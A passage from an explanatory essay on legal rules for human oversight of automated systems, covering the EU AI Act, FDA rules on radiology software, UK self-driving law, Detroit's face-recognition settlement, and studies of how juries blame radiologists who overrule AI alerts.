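| AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns organisations not to treat the change as a broad pause in regulation, since other parts of the Act already apply. Still, many systems will be exempt from Article 14 for longer than the table suggests. A system on the market before the new date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, so a police force that bought a face search program in 2025 could use it for five years before Article 14 applies to it.

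Most of the Act's requirements do not apply directly to cars, which have separate safety rules. The Commission must take Article 14 into account when it writes those rules. The Act also exempts military systems.

### Software that assists and software that decides

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has no general oversight rule like Article 14. It sorts medical imaging software by purpose and sets separate conditions for each category.

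| Category | What the software does | Does a clinician still have to read the image? |
|---|---|---|
| Detection aid | Marks places that may be abnormal | Yes |
| Diagnosis aid | Helps judge how suspicious a spot is | Yes |
| Detection and diagnosis aid | Does both | Yes |
| Triage | Moves urgent scans up the queue | Yes |
| Retinal diagnostic software | Screens for eye disease | Not necessarily |

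The FDA's rule for detection aids, which FindLaw reproduces, excludes using them to replace a qualified radiologist's review. Triage software has an even narrower role. The RAPS chapter *Artificial Intelligence-based Software* advises companies seeking approval to repeat in their applications that such programs only flag and prioritise patients.

IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in April 2018, works without a clinician reading the image. It screens for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can blind people with diabetes. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the eyes, and the program either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months. Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy* describes it as the first authorised device to give a screening decision without needing a clinician to interpret it.

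The FDA based its decision on a study of 900 patients at 10 primary care sites. The program's sensitivity was 87.4% and its specificity 89.5%. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 patients had the disease, the program would refer 87 of them and about 95 patients without it. The other 13 patients with the disease would be told to come back in a year.

These errors are easier to accept than they would be in a cancer clinic. A specialist examines everyone the program refers, so a false alarm usually leads only to an extra visit. Many people with diabetes also miss their yearly eye examination, and without the program their eyes would often go unchecked. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR* limits the program to adults who have diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, which excludes many of the more complicated cases.

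The maker of a detection aid has to show that readers perform better with the program than without it. This is one of the few legal rules that require evidence about the person and the machine together. It tests for augmentation but not complementarity, so a program can pass even if it would do better alone, and the rule would still require a radiologist to read every image.

In April 2026, the FDA rejected a proposal from the company Harrison.ai to let manufacturers that met certain conditions release new programs in the four assistive categories without review. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency looked back at several years of cleared devices in one category. It had put every application on hold at some point, partly because of problems with performance testing, although many of the companies had already brought similar products to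 market.

The petition had also argued that radiologists would readily notice if a program became unsafe, but the FDA disagreed. In breast screening, a radiologist often can't tell whether an alarm is correct until a biopsy settles it, and by then the program may already have contributed to a wrong decision. This is a problem for any law that relies on a person to catch errors. The overseer can stop an obviously broken program, but can't tell from any single scan that the program is missing slightly more cancers than it did last year.

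General-purpose models are starting to enter the same system. Palmer (2026), in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*, describes two programs that draft whole chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to review. Breakthrough designation gives their makers closer contact with the FDA and faster review, but not permission to sell. Makers also can't avoid review by calling such a program decision support, because the exemption for decision support excludes software that analyses a medical image, under the 2026 guidance described in AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*.

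### Work reserved for doctors

Even if the FDA authorised a program to read mammograms on its own, an American clinic couldn't replace its radiologists with it, because federal rules allow only physicians with specified training to interpret mammograms. These physicians must read at least 960 every two years to stay qualified.

Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, wants to change such rules. In Futurism's *America's Largest Hospital System Ready to Start Replacing Radiologists With AI*, he says hospitals could replace many radiologists now if they took on the "regulatory challenge". Radiologists would then read only the mammograms a program had flagged. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, replies that AI-only reading would immediately lead to deaths.

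The screening studies don't fully support either of them. In tests on old mammograms, programs could clear many scans while missing few of the cancers that radiologists had found, which makes Suhail's prediction look too strong. But no large trial has shown that this also works when no person looks at the cleared scans, so a national rule would be risky now.

European law makes a practitioner responsible for each medical X-ray, including evaluating the result. It is less clear how much of the evaluation the practitioner may leave to software. *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026) reports that the German company Vara received a European certificate in September for software that can report normal breast screening examinations in 32 countries without a radiologist reviewing them. Such a certificate lets a company sell its product, but it doesn't override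 a national screening programme's rules on how many doctors must read each scan.

### Who answers for the driving?

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 stops treating the person in the driver's seat as the driver. A minister can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. A company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, is then responsible for how the car drives.

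While the system is on, the person in the driver's seat is a "user-in-charge". The user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for offences such as running a red light, but still has to insure the car and keep it roadworthy. If the car signals for someone to take over, the immunity ends after a set transition period. The signal must leave enough time to respond, and the car must handle the situation safely if nobody does. A robotaxi with no user-in-charge needs a licensed operator instead.

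The Act therefore avoids much of the problem that Bainbridge described, because people only have to respond to a clear signal. But as with Waymo's requests for remote advice, this works only if the software detects that it needs help.

Authorised cars must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a higher standard than the average driver used as the benchmark in most crash statistics. The Act makes it a crime for a company to hide safety information or give false information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously hurt as a result. In 2025, the government said it aimed to put the whole system into effect in the second half of 2027, with pilots of driverless services from spring 2026.

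Many countries, including Britain, Japan and the EU's members, also approve cars under shared UN regulations. These assign the person quite different jobs:

- Regulation 171 covers driver assistance, in which the driver remains responsible and has to watch the road. The car must warn a driver who looks away for about five seconds.
- Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The driver may stop watching but must be ready to take over. If nobody responds to a request within about ten seconds, the car brings itself to a stop.
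- A draft regulation that a UN working party approved in January 2026 covers automated driving more broadly, including cars with no driver. It relies on the manufacturer's evidence of safety and on monitoring after the cars are in use.

A camera can check whether a driver is looking at the road, but not whether the driver is thinking about it. The monitoring that Regulation 171 requires might have caught the operator in Tempe, who was looking at a phone. It would be less likely to catch a driver who stares ahead for an hour but has stopped paying attention.

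International treaty law once assumed that every moving vehicle had a human driver. Since July 2022, an amendment to the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic has treated the requirement for a driver as met if an automated system is driving in accordance with national law.

### What Detroit police may do with a match

Detroit's rules for face searches came out of a lawsuit over the arrest of Robert Williams. In January 2020, officers arrested him in front of his wife and two young daughters over the 2018 theft of watches from a shop, and held him for thirty hours. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, a search with a blurry still from the shop's video had returned his old driving licence photograph. Police then showed his picture in a line-up to a security contractor who had not been there on the day of the theft and had only watched the same video.

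The city settled in June 2024 and paid Williams $300,000. Detroit police now need independent and reliable evidence linking a suspect to the crime before making an arrest based on a face match. The ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* adds that the examiners who run searches must disclose anything that makes a result less reliable, such as a poor picture, and that police may not hold a line-up based on a match alone. In Robert Dillon's case in Florida, such a line-up appeared to confirm the software's mistake.

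The settlement also requires police to review cases from 2017 to 2023 in which they used face recognition, and to tell a prosecutor if they find an arrest made without independent evidence, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) reports that a federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. It also quotes the police department as saying that three people must now approve a match before investigators can use it.

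The evidence rule is probably a better safeguard than the signatures. Three people who look at the same blurry image may all make the same mistake, while a phone record or a witness who was in the shop adds information that the image doesn't contain. But the settlement binds only one police department.

### The case for requiring a person

Calls for human control are strongest where a machine might kill on purpose. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as those that choose and attack targets using sensor data instead of human input. On 21 November 2026, countries at a UN conference in Geneva gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument on such weapons. The experts will also recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons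 regulation* (2026). The Red Cross, which wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, regretted that countries had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* notes that the conference decides by consensus, so any country can block an agreement.

Accountability is one of three arguments for requiring a person that apply well beyond weapons. Someone should be able to explain a decision and face consequences for making it carelessly, and a program can't lose its licence or go to prison. This is a good reason to name a responsible party, but it doesn't have to be the person nearest the machine. Britain's law makes a company answer for a car's driving without requiring anyone to watch it.

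Another is contestability, the chance to challenge a decision before someone with the power to change it. EU data protection law already lets people demand human intervention in many fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. Reviewing a challenged decision is easier than live oversight because the person who complains can bring new evidence. Dillon's lawyer could show that Dillon had been at work, which a reviewer could not have learned by comparing the two faces.

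The third argument is that designers can't foresee every case. Uber's software did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, which any driver knows can happen. A person should be most useful in rare cases like this, but also has the least practice with them.

### Green's objection

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some prohibit decisions made entirely by software. Others require that officials be free to overrule the software, or that their involvement be "meaningful". Green argues that these policies rest on the untested assumption that people can do the oversight asked of them. Much of the evidence suggests that they can't. People follow bad advice, overrule good advice and often fail to make the final decision more accurate.

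If that is right, a human oversight rule can be harmful as well as useless. An agency can adopt a faulty system and reassure the public that a person checks every result, which makes the system look legitimate without making it safer. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the software can blame the person who does the checking.

Williams's arrest, which Green discusses, fits this argument. The search result sent to police carried a warning that it was only a lead and not grounds for arrest. A detective, a contractor and a magistrate all played a part before the arrest, but the detective's warrant application left out the information that would have shown the magistrate how weak the match was.

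Green would put the burden on institutions instead. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public would review this justification before the agency could use the algorithm.

Green's claim that people can't oversee machines doesn't hold for all image-reading tasks. The knee and chest X-ray studies support it, but endoscopists recognised much of the bad advice that machines gave them about colon growths. Whether oversight works depends on the task, the people and the display, which is a strong reason to ask for evidence in each case.

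### Testing the team

The 2025 position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes possible tests for Article 14, from simple checklists to experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that staff attended a course, but only an experiment can show whether they press the button at the right time.

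Such an experiment would also have to test the machine alone, to show whether requiring a person improves accuracy. If the machine is more accurate alone than with a person, lawmakers should be able to say what else the requirement gives patients or suspects, such as a person who can hear their objections.

It is hard to test how well people catch a good machine's mistakes, because it makes so few. If a program is wrong on 2% of scans, a reader would have to go through 2,500 ordinary scans to see 50 mistakes. If the reader caught 40 of them, the true catch rate could still be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. Testers could add extra mistakes to save time, but because of the prevalence effect, the test would probably overstate the reader's usual catch rate.

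A large hospital group could collect enough cases in normal use by recording every disagreement and what the patient turned out to have. A small clinic or police force would see too few cases, so a regulator might have to pool results from many of them. Police also often can't tell whether a search gave the right answer, because a case may end without anyone finding the culprit.

### The moral crumple zone

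A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that human operators can absorb blame in a similar way. When an automated system fails, responsibility falls on the nearest person, even if that person had little control over the system, and this protects the system's reputation and its makers.

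One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel made it appear closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The operators relied on the light and made the accident worse. Another case is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 into the Atlantic. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at that height stalled the aircraft. The pilots made mistakes, but other people had designed the conditions that made those mistakes likely.

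The aftermath of the crash in Tempe partly fits this pattern. In 2019, a county attorney decided there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Prosecutors charged the safety operator with negligent homicide in 2020. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, though accident investigators had also blamed Uber.

The operator was still partly at fault for streaming a television show instead of watching the road, because watching the road was possible, at least at that moment. Elish's idea is more useful for asking whether it was reasonable to expect anyone to keep watching for hours, night after night. Britain's new immunity wouldn't have protected the operator, because it covers authorised self-driving cars, and in an ordinary road trial the safety driver is still legally the driver.

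Radiologists are in a similar position. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a review, notes that traditional legal doctrine holds the clinician liable for a medical error, and that sharing decisions with software complicates this. The manufacturer of an assistive program can point out that the doctor made the final decision. American Medical Association policy is that developers should accept liability for software that decides alone, and IDx-DR's maker agreed to do so. A company that labels its program as an aid can therefore leave more of the legal risk with doctors.

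### What jurors think of an overruled alarm

Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how people judge a radiologist in this position. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the experiment, in which more than 1,300 members of the public read about two lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other, an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died. The mistake in each case stayed the same, but the researchers varied what participants learned about the software. The table shows how many participants sided with the patient.

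| What participants learned | Brain | Chest |
|---|---|---|
| No software was involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| Software missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| Software flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Participants were much more likely to blame the radiologist for overruling an alarm. Software that had made the same mistake did little to protect the radiologist from blame, since the differences between the first two rows could be chance. Participants were more lenient when they also learned how often the software was wrong. This makes sense, because jurors otherwise hear only about the real alarm that a radiologist dismissed, when the radiologist may also have dismissed dozens of false ones that week.

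Hindsight makes this worse. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed in the 1990s that once someone points out an abnormality, jurors can see it too and find it hard to excuse an expert who didn't. Most of the radiologists who overlooked the gorilla on a lung scan would also have looked careless to a jury. When software has marked the abnormality, the patient's lawyer can show jurors the marked image.

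A follow-up study suggests that the order of work also affects blame. In the brain case, 282 participants read that the software had correctly flagged the bleeding and that the radiologist had still missed it. Some were told that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after the alarm, and others that the radiologist had looked before seeing the software's result and again afterwards. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports that 74.7% sided against the radiologist who had looked once, and 52.9% against the one who had looked twice. The second figure is close to the 56.3% for a radiologist who had no software.

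Bernstein told AJMC that practices face a trade-off, because reading twice takes longer but reduces legal risk. The patient in the story was harmed just as badly either way, so the second look protected only the doctor. If giving their own answer first makes radiologists who already overrule the program too often even less willing to accept its advice, the hospital could lower its legal risk but miss more disease.

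Real juries hear expert evidence and discuss it before reaching a verdict, whereas these participants read a short account of a case and answered alone. Most malpractice claims never reach a jury. The experiments are better evidence of what radiologists and their insurers have reason to fear than of how often courts will rule against them.

### Too much deferring and too many alarms

Fear of a lawsuit can change where a radiologist draws the line between normal and suspicious. Suppose a needless follow-up does one unit of harm and a missed disease does 19. If p is the chance of disease, following up is better for patients when 19p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 5%. Now suppose a possible lawsuit makes a miss feel 20 units worse to the radiologist. The threshold drops to 1 / (1 + 39), or 2.5%. The radiologist will then follow up on patients with a 3% or 4% chance of disease, although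 doing so causes more harm than good overall.

If jurors blame a doctor more for overruling an alarm, radiologists face more pressure to recall the patient when the software flags a scan. In the screening example, 99 of the 108 alarms per 1,000 scans are false. A radiologist afraid to dismiss any of them would recall all 99 healthy women, and the human check would only add time. A milder form of this may have occurred with the pulmonary embolism program.

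Fear of lawsuits can also make doctors defer to a program when choosing treatment. In a 2021 experiment by Kevin Tobia and colleagues, about 2,000 adults judged doctors who had harmed a patient after getting a program's advice on a drug dose. Accepting advice to give standard care protected doctors from blame, but rejecting advice to give unusual care offered no similar protection. Doctors who want to avoid lawsuits are therefore safest following a program that recommends the usual treatment, even when the patient needs something different.

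*Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions permanently store the software's findings with the images, where a patient's lawyer could later find them. These records add to the pressure on doctors. The paper cites a survey in which more than 52% of breast imaging specialists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. But a hospital needs the same records to find out whether its readers' corrections help. Deleting them would protect doctors but prevent the hospital from learning from the disagreements. It would be better to show a court the full record, including all the false alarms the doctor rightly dismissed.

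### What radiologists want

Radiologists don't agree on who should be legally responsible for harm involving AI. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41% expected the radiologist to take responsibility and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

Their societies have been more united on keeping radiologists involved. In 2020, the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America asked the FDA to wait before creating an approval route for software that works alone, including programs that only identify normal scans. According to Ridley, in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*, they believed such software was not close to being safe enough, partly because nobody had good ways to show that it would work at different hospitals. The societies represent people whose jobs are at stake, but the concern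 was reasonable, because two years earlier the pneumonia network had been found to have learned to recognise hospitals. Large screening trials since then have weakened the societies' argument more for mammograms than for most other scans.

On 1 December 2026, the American College of Radiology launched what *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) calls the first accreditation programme for radiology facilities that use AI. The programme will assess how a facility governs, introduces and monitors its AI software, starting with 10 pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*). This is closer to Green's institutional oversight than to a rule that a radiologist must sign each report. A facility's monitoring could catch a threshold that does not suit a new scanner, which a radiologist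 looking at one patient at a time would probably miss.
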